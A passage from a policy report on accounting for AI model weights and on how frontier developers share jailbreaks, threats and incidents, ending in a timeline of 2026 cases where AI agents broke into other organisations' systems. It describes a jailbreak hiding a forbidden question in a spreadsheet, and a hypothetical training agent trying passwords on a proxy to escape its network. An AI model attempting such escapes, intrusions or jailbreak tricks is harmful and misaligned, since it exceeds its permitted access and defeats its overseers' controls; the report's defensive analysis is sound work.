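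In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open weights. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that the signatories acknowledged that developers lose some control after release, but preferred targeted safeguards. Open release also lets anyone test the developer's claims about the model, which is an advantage for disclosure.

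Theft may stay hidden for a long time. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. Google discovered this in December 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The files were technical documents rather than model weights, but for a year and a half Google could have declared in good faith that nobody else had those documents.

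Distillation transfers a model's abilities without copying its weights. In court in 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that xAI had used OpenAI's models to produce training data. According to AI Central, OpenAI describes this as an admission that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service, while Musk called the practice standard in the industry. An admission under oath is much better evidence than a competitor's accusation, but companies rarely make one, and this one came too late for OpenAI to prevent the distillation.

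Know-how can also move between developers without a company being sold. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders of the AI developer Inflection and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Because Inflection remained a separate company, a form that covered only company sales would have had no place to record the deal.

### Why nobody can prove that no other copy exists

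A developer can easily prove that it holds a particular file, such as a model's weights. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string. Months later, an inspector can repeat the calculation on the developer's computer. If the strings match, the file is almost certainly identical.

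Finding a second copy of a model would disprove a developer's claim that there is only one, but to prove the claim, an inspector would have to search every storage device in the world. Destroying a file in front of witnesses doesn't help either, because the developer may have the same file in another building. By contrast, when the United States cut up old B-52 bombers under START I, it left the pieces in the Arizona desert for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them, and those aircraft would never fly again.

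Governments signed arms treaties even though inspectors could never prove that a country had no hidden missiles. But missiles need factories, fuel and trained crews, and spies may notice any of them, which limits how many a government could plausibly hide. This limit doesn't apply to copies of a model, which can be hidden on a storage device small enough to fit in a drawer.

Running a copied model takes more hardware than copying it. A one-terabyte model needs 16 H100s, which draw about 22 kilowatts, including their share of the servers and network. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost $32 an hour to rent. A thief could probably run dozens of hacking agents on them without attracting attention. To serve millions of users or run a huge number of agents, the thief would need thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

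Developers could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them. Copies would be unusable without the key, but a key is usually only 32 bytes long and even easier to copy than the model. The method works only if the chip creates the key and never releases it, and if no readable copy of the weights has ever existed elsewhere. Few if any current frontier models meet the second condition. Baker and colleagues say some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips, but they expect evaders to get around checks that rely on them until researchers solve several technical problems.

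Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. A cap of about 2.2 megabits per second on outgoing traffic would make copying one terabyte take 42 days. This is a good defence against remote hackers because it gives security staff time to notice. It doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, and it can't reassure a rival about the developer's own conduct, because the developer can lift the limit.

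Copied models lose commercial value with age. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Epoch AI that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A competitor gains little by stealing a model if it could download a comparable one for free a year later. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus can still do so after a better model appears.

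### Declaring hardware instead of software

Since nobody can count copies, many researchers propose monitoring chips and data centres instead. Shoker and colleagues explain that efforts to detect misuse of AI internationally have focused on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. The ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues examine are meant to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs, in one case with chips that report their own location, and none involves counting model files.

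Chips are a lot like missiles in this respect. Only a few companies can make the best ones, each chip can be in only one place, and a full rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips weighs more than a tonne. A government that knows where the chips are can limit who trains a frontier model or serves one to millions of people, even if it does not know who holds the weights.

Shoker and colleagues don't think hardware controls are enough. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a given ability requires. Users can also adapt a finished model cheaply, access one over the internet or download an open one. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, far more than the 16 chips in the example above.

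Monitoring should still centre on hardware to determine who can build a frontier model, because training one takes so many chips. Hardware monitoring is much less useful for determining who can use a model once it exists. Chips that keep a secure record of which models they loaded could eventually help with both.

### Declaring events instead of inventories

A developer could send a notice whenever control of a model changes, instead of listing its models at fixed dates. Copies between its own servers wouldn't count. The notice would cover weights that go to another organisation, access for a major new partner, a change of owner, and any known or suspected loss. It could be short:

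- an identifier for the model, such as its hash
- who had control before and who has it now
- whether the recipient gets the weights or only access
- the start date and any end date
- whether the recipient may pass the model on

Most of these notices should go to a trusted third party or the home government, because they could reveal a developer's customer list to its rivals. Notices that a model has been leaked or stolen should go out faster and to more recipients. If Meta had sent one on the day LLaMA leaked, every recipient would have known to stop relying on the list of approved holders. Because the state laws don't require a developer to report a theft of weights that injures nobody, a voluntary notice may be the only way others find out.

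Event notices miss any theft that the developer doesn't detect. They also depend on the developer's willingness to report something embarrassing. Distillation may look like ordinary use, so the developer may never identify an event to declare.

Another option is to keep the inventory and update it more often. If a declared fact about a model changes at random, on average once every 60 days, the chance that a declaration is still correct after *t* days is e^(−*t*/60).

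| Time between declarations | Chance that the old one is wrong when the next is due | Share of the time that the latest one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 99.8% | 84% |
| Three months | 78% | 49% |
| One month | 39% | 21% |
| One week | 11% | 6% |
| One day | 2% | 1% |

The Cursor entry changed about three times as often, so its figures would be worse. Moving from yearly to monthly declarations brings most of the improvement. Daily declarations would be practical only if computers produced and read them, since people already neglect yearly forms on biological research. However short the interval, a thief can still finish copying a model before the next declaration. A sensible compromise might be for developers to report events within three days and submit a full list every quarter, so that a third party could check that the notices account for every change.

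### Recognising a declared model

A third party that receives a list of models needs a way to tell whether a file someone finds online is one of them. A hash identifies an exact copy, but if someone alters even one bit of the file, its hash changes completely. The file will no longer match if someone compresses the weights from 8 bits to 4 or trains the model for another minute.

Developers need fingerprints that survive changes to a model. One method is to compare weights directly, because a lightly retrained copy usually keeps weights very close to the original's. Another is to train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. In January 2024, an anonymous user published a compressed model that performed suspiciously well. The French developer Mistral confirmed that it was one of its older models. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and Mistral's chief executive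 said the copy carried a watermark.

A developer can also fingerprint a model unintentionally. In 2024, a Chinese team showed that a model by Stanford University students was a copy of its own. Both models could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo strips that the team had scanned and labelled but never published, and they made the same mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

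In both cases, someone had put the copy online. If a spy agency steals a model and uses it only internally, nobody outside the agency can test it. Distillation also usually defeats fingerprints in the weights, because the new model has different weights, although a hidden behavior may occasionally carry over. Fingerprints are still worth having because they require few resources and help settle disputes.

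### Custody logs

A developer can keep a log that records the time, the person, the file's hash and the destination each time somebody exports the model weights or opens a readable copy. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can change an old entry without changing every later one. Once a day, the developer sends the latest hash to a third party.

The third party learns nothing about the developer's customers from that string, but if a dispute arises a year later, it can use the string to check whether the developer has rewritten the log. It can also compare the log with records of network traffic. An outbound transfer of two terabytes on a night with no log entry would need an explanation.

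A custody log is the best remedy for honest mistakes, such as when a company forgets which cloud still holds an old checkpoint. It is much weaker against deliberate evasion, because an engineer with enough access can copy weights from a running server without using the export system, and a developer can leave a secret transfer out of the log. The developer also has to keep the log going after a transfer, so the recipient must run one too.

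### Duties on the recipient

Governments that sell weapons often set conditions on what happens to them after the sale. Wasil and colleagues describe the US Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check some arms exports before approving the licence, again before shipment and sometimes after delivery. They suggest a similar system for AI chips. A licence for model weights could require the recipient to keep a custody log, admit inspectors, report losses within a day and get permission before passing the model on. Inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden copy, but they could check whether the recipient's security is adequate.

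Developers already use contracts in this way. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI relied on that clause when it announced the cutoff in August. The new agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic points out that neither company has explained these protections, so nobody else can tell whether they would prevent distillation.

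OpenAI could threaten to end Cursor's access because Cursor never held the weights. A licensee that holds the weights can stop cooperating and keep using the model. The developer can then only sue, and if it released the weights openly, it doesn't know whom to sue.

When a whole company is sold, the buyer normally takes over its contracts, but a public pledge may not be a contract. xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, and it isn't obvious that they bind its new owner, SpaceX. A simple rule would require the new owner to file a new declaration within 30 days stating which of the old promises it accepts. New York will require a statement of ownership only every two years.

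### Registers of arms transfers

Since 1992, governments have voluntarily reported their annual imports and exports of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft, to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms. The register's best feature is that the seller and the buyer report separately. If one country reports selling 40 tanks and the other reports buying 25, anyone can see the discrepancy. Two developers, or a developer and a cloud company, could likewise each file a notice when one transfers a model to the other.

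More than 120 states reported in the peak years around 2000, but participation later fell sharply. A yearly report works fairly well for tanks because they take years to order and deliver, and they usually cross a border where customs officers can see them. But a model can change hands many times in a year without leaving a public record.

A smaller group of about 40 states exchanges information on arms and dual-use exports under the Wassenaar Arrangement and agrees on lists of goods and technologies to control. In 2013 the members added hacking software to those lists, in one of the few attempts to apply arms control to cyber weapons. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered the tools and information they used to find and fix flaws. The US government withdrew its first draft of the rules, and in 2017 the members added exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding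 to attacks. A register of AI models would have the same difficulty, because criminals and software owners can use the same model to find flaws.

A US rule from January 2025 would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not of open ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Nobody therefore knows how well officials could have enforced it when weights can be sent abroad in 13 minutes.

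### What cyber weapons suggest about reporting losses

Governments have had more success agreeing on how to use cyber weapons than on who may have them. In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries proposed voluntary rules, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. None of the rules required a state to list its hacking tools. A list would have been impossible to check, and it could have ruined the tools by leading software makers to fix the flaws those tools exploit.

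A notice that a tool has been lost is much more useful. The US National Security Agency had a hacking tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. After learning that someone had stolen it, the agency warned Microsoft, according to press reports, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The March fix protected computers against EternalBlue, but many organisations had not installed it.

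Copying the model takes 13 minutes, so after a theft the developer and its partners should assume that the thief already has the whole file. Nobody can issue a fix that disables a stolen model. But if the developer reports the loss quickly, it and its partners can use the same model to search important software for the flaws the thief would find, and start fixing them first.

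## Sharing incidents, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities between developers

A warning allowed Microsoft to fix the Windows flaw exploited by EternalBlue, a stolen hacking tool, before the thieves published the tool. Frontier AI developers have one established channel for giving each other such warnings, run by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). It is much better suited to warnings about attacks by outsiders than to warnings about a developer's own mistakes.

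### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has had a mandate to set up secure information sharing since its launch in July 2023. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling what the companies could exchange and which legal protections they needed. The FMF also tried out briefings, for example by helping to notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks (prompts that make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse) that Anthropic had published.

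All six members signed the agreement in March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The FMF's examples are jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who is behind an attempt, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
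- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely, for example by training on artificial examples that fill a known safety gap
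- preparing for incidents
- testing models
- improving safeguards
- doing safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems

Under these limits, a company can admit that a prompt defeats its model without permitting rivals to use the admission in a sales pitch. The limits would be hard to enforce, because engineers who learn something about training models from a competitor's warning can't forget it when they return to product work.

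The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

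These claims come from the FMF itself, which has not given an example that outsiders could check. It has not published the text of the agreement, how many items members exchanged, how quickly they sent them, or what happens to a member that withholds or misuses a warning. The published description could apply equally to a channel that carried five items in its first year or five thousand. The FMF could publish the number of items in each category and the typical delay between discovery and warning without revealing anything about a particular company.

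### Who is outside the agreement

SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) is not a member of the FMF. Neither are Nvidia, Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada or the Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

These gaps matter because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of characters they developed on open models could also defeat the safeguards of some closed ones, including ChatGPT. A developer outside the FMF may therefore release a model with a weakness that six of its competitors already know about.

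In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In June, its executive director told a US House subcommittee that the FMF had six member firms, all of them parties to the agreement (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The FMF's page of programme milestones, *FMF Information Sharing*, showed no new participant at that time.

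Some of the missing companies have signed other documents. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of a voluntary US accord of 29 September. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Mistral and Cohere joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security", an international declaration that Google and Meta had not signed. Only OpenAI and Anthropic belong to all three groups, so a company that wanted to warn every frontier developer would still have to contact some of them individually.

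### A jailbreak from discovery to fix

The FMF has not published its procedure, but this kind of channel needs about seven steps. Suppose company A discovers that users can hide a forbidden question in a half-finished spreadsheet and ask the model to fill in the empty cells.

1. **Detect.** On Monday, A's monitoring software flags a conversation in which the model gave advice on growing a dangerous bacterium. An analyst repeats the trick, and it works seven times out of ten.
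2. **Classify.** The trick gets around a safeguard, so it is a vulnerability. A treats it as urgent because the answer concerned biology.
3. **Remove secrets.** The analyst deletes the user's identity, the model's hidden instructions and any detail of how the monitor works. She replaces the dangerous question with a milder one that the model also normally refuses.
4. **Choose recipients.** The teams that work on biological safeguards at the other five members need the warning. Their product teams don't.
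5. **Send.** On Tuesday, A sends the pattern, the success rate and a suggested fix, with a reminder of the permitted uses and a request not to publish for 30 days.
6. **Act.** Company B finds that the trick works on its own model four times out of ten, and trains the model to refuse such spreadsheets. Company C's model already refuses them.
7. **Report back.** On Friday, B tells A that the trick also works with a half-finished calendar. A's fix had missed that version.

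Reporting back is easy to neglect, but it helps the sender too. Without B's message, A would still have a vulnerability in its model and wouldn't know whether anyone had read the warning.

A also had little to lose by sending the warning. A jailbreak is a piece of text, so A could share it without sharing details of the model or its training. Every developer has had models that users could jailbreak, so admitting to one more is hardly embarrassing. Users often post jailbreaks online anyway, so A often gains very little by keeping one secret.

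### Where a near miss gets stuck

Suppose A is training an agent to repair software inside a sealed network. The agent finds a forgotten proxy server, a machine that relays traffic to the internet, and starts trying passwords on it. An engineer working on something else notices and disconnects the server before the agent gets through.

The engineer first has to decide that the event is worth writing up, even though no alarm went off, nobody complained, and removing the server took five minutes. If she does write it up, the report will probably get stuck at the second step, because the event doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Nobody attacked the model, so it isn't a threat. The FMF's definition of a vulnerability might cover it, since the agent was not working as intended, but all the examples involve someone trying to defeat a model's safeguards. "Model autonomy" is listed under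 capabilities of concern, which would let A report that its agent can look for a way out, but the other companies mainly need to know that it did so unprompted and which hole it found.

Removing the secrets is harder too. Readers can understand what the agent did only if they know its task, how training rewarded it, which tools it could use and how the network was set up. These details are among A's most valuable secrets, and the model may be one that A hasn't announced. If A removes them all, the other companies learn only that an agent tried to leave its test network, and they can't do much with that.

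A's lawyers will then ask whether the event counts under a state reporting law and whether a written report could later become evidence in court. Even if they approve sharing the report, A has no deadline for sending it and no one outside the company will notice if it doesn't, so the report will probably stay in A's files.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels instead of compulsory ones. For that to work, the main voluntary channel needs a clear place for them, which it lacks. At a workshop in May 2026, the Forum also stressed that it has no part in compulsory incident reporting.

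A simple remedy would be to add a fourth category for failures of control. The form could have fields for what the agent had permission to do, what it did, which barrier failed, which held and how anyone found out. A could fill in all five in a paragraph without describing the task or the reward. Other developers would learn to look for forgotten proxy servers, and they would learn that engineers rather than alarms caught this incident.

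Signatories of the Paris call promise more information sharing and early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The promise is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

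### Why companies keep failures to themselves

A new category would not give companies a reason to use it, because the company that reports a failure bears the burden and embarrassment while everyone else benefits.

Suppose that a company loses 3 units by reporting a near miss, through staff time, legal risk and possible damage to its reputation, and that the report is worth 1 unit to each of the other five FMF members. The report benefits the group as a whole, because the others gain 5 in total, but the company that writes it only loses. If all six members share one report each, every company loses 3 and gains 5, which leaves it 2 better off than if nobody shares. But a company that stays silent while the others share gains 5 and loses nothing. Each company is 3 better off staying silent, whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

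Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive information could change the result. Let *q* be the probability that the others notice a company's silence and cut it off. Sharing is worth 2, and silence is worth 5(1 − *q*), so sharing is better when

2 > 5(1 − *q*), or *q* > 60%.

Other companies are unlikely to notice a hidden near miss that often. A company that reports none may be hiding them or may not be looking for them. The rule should work better for jailbreaks, because companies can test a competitor's released model and ask why it already resists one that nobody had reported.

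Anonymous reports would reduce the embarrassment, but a member that receives one would still know it came from one of five companies. If the report mentions an agent that repairs software on a very large cluster, there may be only two candidates. The FMF could combine several reports and send them out once a quarter, which would hide the source better but delay the warning.

Companies sometimes publish their own failures. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act against their instructions, and released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). By then, the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A company in that position may gain more from appearing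 open than it loses by admitting six more problems. A developer with no publicly known incidents has less reason to disclose its failures.

### Sharing evidence on distillation

Rival developers share information much more willingly when they have a common opponent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the FMF to exchange information on distillation. They wanted to detect customers, especially in China, who were using it to copy their models in violation of their terms of service.

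The full report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, cites an anonymous source as saying that US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its model's abilities through distillation.

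In these cases, the company sharing the information is the victim, so it has nothing to be ashamed of, and it needs the other companies to act. If Anthropic blocks a group of fake accounts and says nothing, the people behind them can open new ones at OpenAI, train a similar model and undercut Anthropic's prices. A warning that leads OpenAI to block them too protects both companies' sales, whereas reporting a near miss does not help the reporting company in this way.

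The companies also have a safety argument. Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that protecting critical infrastructure will fail unless someone also addresses distillation. The risk is real, but countering it also serves the members' commercial interests. The agreement limits several uses to "safety and security purposes only", but its text is secret, so outsiders can't tell how the members apply that limit to evidence that also protects their revenue.

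Even in this case, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies shared less than they wanted to because they weren't sure what competition law allowed. The companies had also not shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation. Still, the case suggests that the FMF's technical and legal arrangements work well enough when members want to use them. If members rarely report near misses, the main reason is more likely to be incentives than a lack of secure software.

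### Aviation's confidential reports

Other industries had to solve the same problem, often after a fatal accident that a warning could have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

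The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976, the space agency NASA took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

- A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
- An analyst may telephone for details, then removes everything that could identify the person.
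- NASA sends urgent hazards to whoever can fix them and puts a selection of the anonymous reports in a public database.
- If the regulator later discovers the violation, the reporter can avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they filed within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

People report to NASA's aviation safety system because it protects them from a penalty they have reason to fear. AI developers lack most of the conditions that make this work. An AI engineer has no licence to lose, so immunity would offer her little. She may also breach her contract if she reports a near miss outside the company, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. Legislators could protect developers from fines in return for prompt reports, but the state laws make so few events reportable that developers would gain little from the protection.

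Aviation also gets about 100,000 reports a year, which lets NASA find patterns among minor events and makes individual reporters harder to identify. Meserole wants AI channels to concentrate on "signal rather than volume" so that important warnings don't get lost. That makes sense for jailbreaks, which need to be fixed quickly, but less sense for near misses, because a single near miss, such as a forgotten proxy server, looks like bad luck until several companies report the same thing.

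A later aviation programme may be a better model for companies. Since 2007, US airlines have pooled flight data and safety reports through MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. An airline can compare its rate of, for instance, badly executed approaches with the industry average, but it can't see any named competitor's rate. A developer might agree to a similar comparison of how often its agents try to get around their controls, provided all the companies counted these attempts the same way.

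### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

Something similar happened in nuclear power. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, but they discovered the problem in time. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake but left the valve open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. After the first event, engineers at the manufacturer had argued for sending out clearer instructions, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island.

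Later in 1979, the US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work for a couple of weeks and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but INPO has shown them, with the plants' names, to all of its members' chief executives together.

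Utilities accept this partly because they fear that a meltdown at another company's plant could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The grades also affect the premiums they pay to the industry's insurance company. If a plant ignores INPO, the government regulator can shut it down. The regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO then sharply criticised the management of the plant's owner, whose chief executive left early the next year.

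AI developers also fear that an incident at one company will bring tighter control of them all. The incidents of 2026 led to calls for such control, even of companies whose agents had stayed within their permitted limits. But AI developers have no common insurer, and no US federal regulator can shut down a frontier model for poor safety practices. They also compete directly, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies. A nuclear engineer from Ohio could inspect a Pennsylvania plant without learning anything that would win customers from it, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete.

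Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working together on standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to press reports cited by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set standards for reporting incidents, testing models and certifying auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

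Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned AI safety body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. The AI body would start without government oversight, and its enforcement powers are unclear. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Without compulsory membership or a regulator behind it, the new body would lack much of the pressure that made stockbrokers and nuclear utilities cooperate.

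### Cybersecurity's sharing centres

The FMF's channel most resembles the information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, that banks, power companies and other industries use to warn each other about hackers. US banks founded theirs in 1999. When criminals attack one bank, it can send the others the internet addresses the attackers used and the digital fingerprints of their malicious files. The recipients' computers can often block these automatically. Members commonly label each message with a colour that shows how widely it may be shared, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

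Banks share information about attacks because the same criminals may soon target them with a method another bank has already seen. The information is also easy to send and reveals little about a bank's own failings. Congress added legal protection for such sharing in 2015, but many members of these schemes still receive much more information than they contribute.

Most of these conditions already hold for jailbreaks, hackers and distillation, which the FMF seems to handle best. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a new sharing centre for AI, partly to counter distillation. Meserole would rather build on existing channels, including the ISACs, because trusted relationships take time to form. But an ISAC wouldn't solve the problem with near misses. Banks use theirs mainly to share information about attackers and their tools, and are much less eager to disclose the mistakes by their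 own employees that let attackers in.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

Disclosing a dangerous new capability is different because other developers may not be the people who most need to know. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, the grid operators need the warning, while telling a rival developer might only reveal that such a model is possible.

In 2024, researchers proposed a system for these cases, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, with three roles. Finders discover the capability, and they can be the developer's own staff, outside testers, independent researchers or government evaluators. A coordinator, preferably a US government office, receives the reports and decides which ones matter. Defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and the owners of vulnerable systems, then act on those reports.

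In the power-grid example, the developer finds the ability halfway through a training run and tells the coordinator. The coordinator passes the report to the government's cybersecurity agency, which repeats the test. The developer then uses the same model to search the grid software for flaws, and the operators fix them before the public or any attacker hears about the model. The plan works only if attackers either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. For a model with open weights, the private warning therefore has to come before release, since attackers can download the model afterwards.

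The idea of sharing this information comes from how security researchers report software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which the researcher will publish it. The deadline pressures companies that would prefer to do nothing. Independent researchers can pressure AI developers in the same way, but only over models they can access. When a developer's own staff find a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, outsiders don't know there is anything to publish.

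The proposal therefore combines voluntary and compulsory reports and asks for legal protection for those who report. Several AI developers already have voluntary arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests models. But the federal duty to report test results ended when President Biden's order was revoked, and no US office is responsible for passing warnings from all developers to everyone who could act on them.

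Developers may be more willing to report a dangerous capability than a near miss, because reporting the capability also advertises how powerful their model is. They might therefore exaggerate, and the coordinator could reduce that risk by having someone else repeat the test.

### Singapore's proposal

On 28 October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting on frontier AI that Finland and Norway hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, interested countries and other parties would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and use the results to decide whether a wider system was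 worth building.

Wong compared the plan to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. He also pointed out that knowledge about the safety of frontier models currently comes from the companies that make them. Governments and businesses see serious failures when they use these models, including some that harm nobody and that existing rules don't require anyone to report.

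Collecting reports from users would avoid part of the incentive problem. A hospital whose AI agent tries to delete patient records can report this without harming the reputation of its own product, and it would want the developer to fix the fault. It might still keep quiet to avoid alarming patients, so the pilot program would need to keep the names of those who report confidential, as NASA does.

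However, users can't report incidents they don't see, such as the near miss with the proxy server, which took place during training on a model that no customer had used. Users also rarely know why a model failed. If a hospital in Singapore and a bank in Norway each report an agent that ignored an order to stop, only the developer can check its records and tell them whether the failures have the same cause. A pilot without developers could therefore collect useful warnings, but its participants would struggle to explain them.

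## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. None of the four companies intended this. All four had signed the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) information-sharing agreement, so the incidents are a good test of what companies disclose when the news is embarrassing.

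### When each incident became known

The dates below come from the companies' statements where possible and otherwise mostly from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). A dash marks a date these sources don't give.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Affected party told | Public disclosure (days after the event) | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: about 13 July. OpenAI: 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July (5). OpenAI: 21 July (10) | The victim's own detection, then an alert at OpenAI |
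| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July (91 to 120 for the earliest) | OpenAI's admission, then a search of Anthropic's records |
| Meta and another company | — | — | — | 5 August | Probably Anthropic's admission or the testing contractor they shared |
| Google and three companies | May | — | — | 18 September (110 to 140) | An inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal* |
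| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | 24 September (98) | OpenAI's notice to the government, then the prime minister |
| Suspected OpenAI agents and Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | — | 28 September | 28 September (123 and 111) | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic and a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | — | — | 9 October (83) | Anthropic's own report |
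| Anthropic's model in UK government tests | Summer | — | — | 23 October, by Anthropic | A government tester's work, then Anthropic's review |
| A research company's agents and Epoch AI | 20 October | — | — | By 16 November (27) | The target's own detection |

Several of these events happened in April, May or June, but no developer disclosed any of them before Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it.

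Each delay includes the time a company took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the earliest of its break-ins, three more to notify the victims and another three to tell the public. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. Both companies disclosed the incidents quickly once they knew, so better monitoring would have saved much more time than a stricter disclosure deadline.

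The Australian case is harder to judge because the date when OpenAI discovered the break-in is missing. OpenAI told the government 84 days after the break-in. That means it kept quiet for nearly three months if it found out in June, but was about as prompt as it had been with Hugging Face if it found out in early September, while reviewing old records. Developers should include the date of discovery in every disclosure so that others can distinguish late detection from late reporting.

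### Who discovered the attack on Hugging Face

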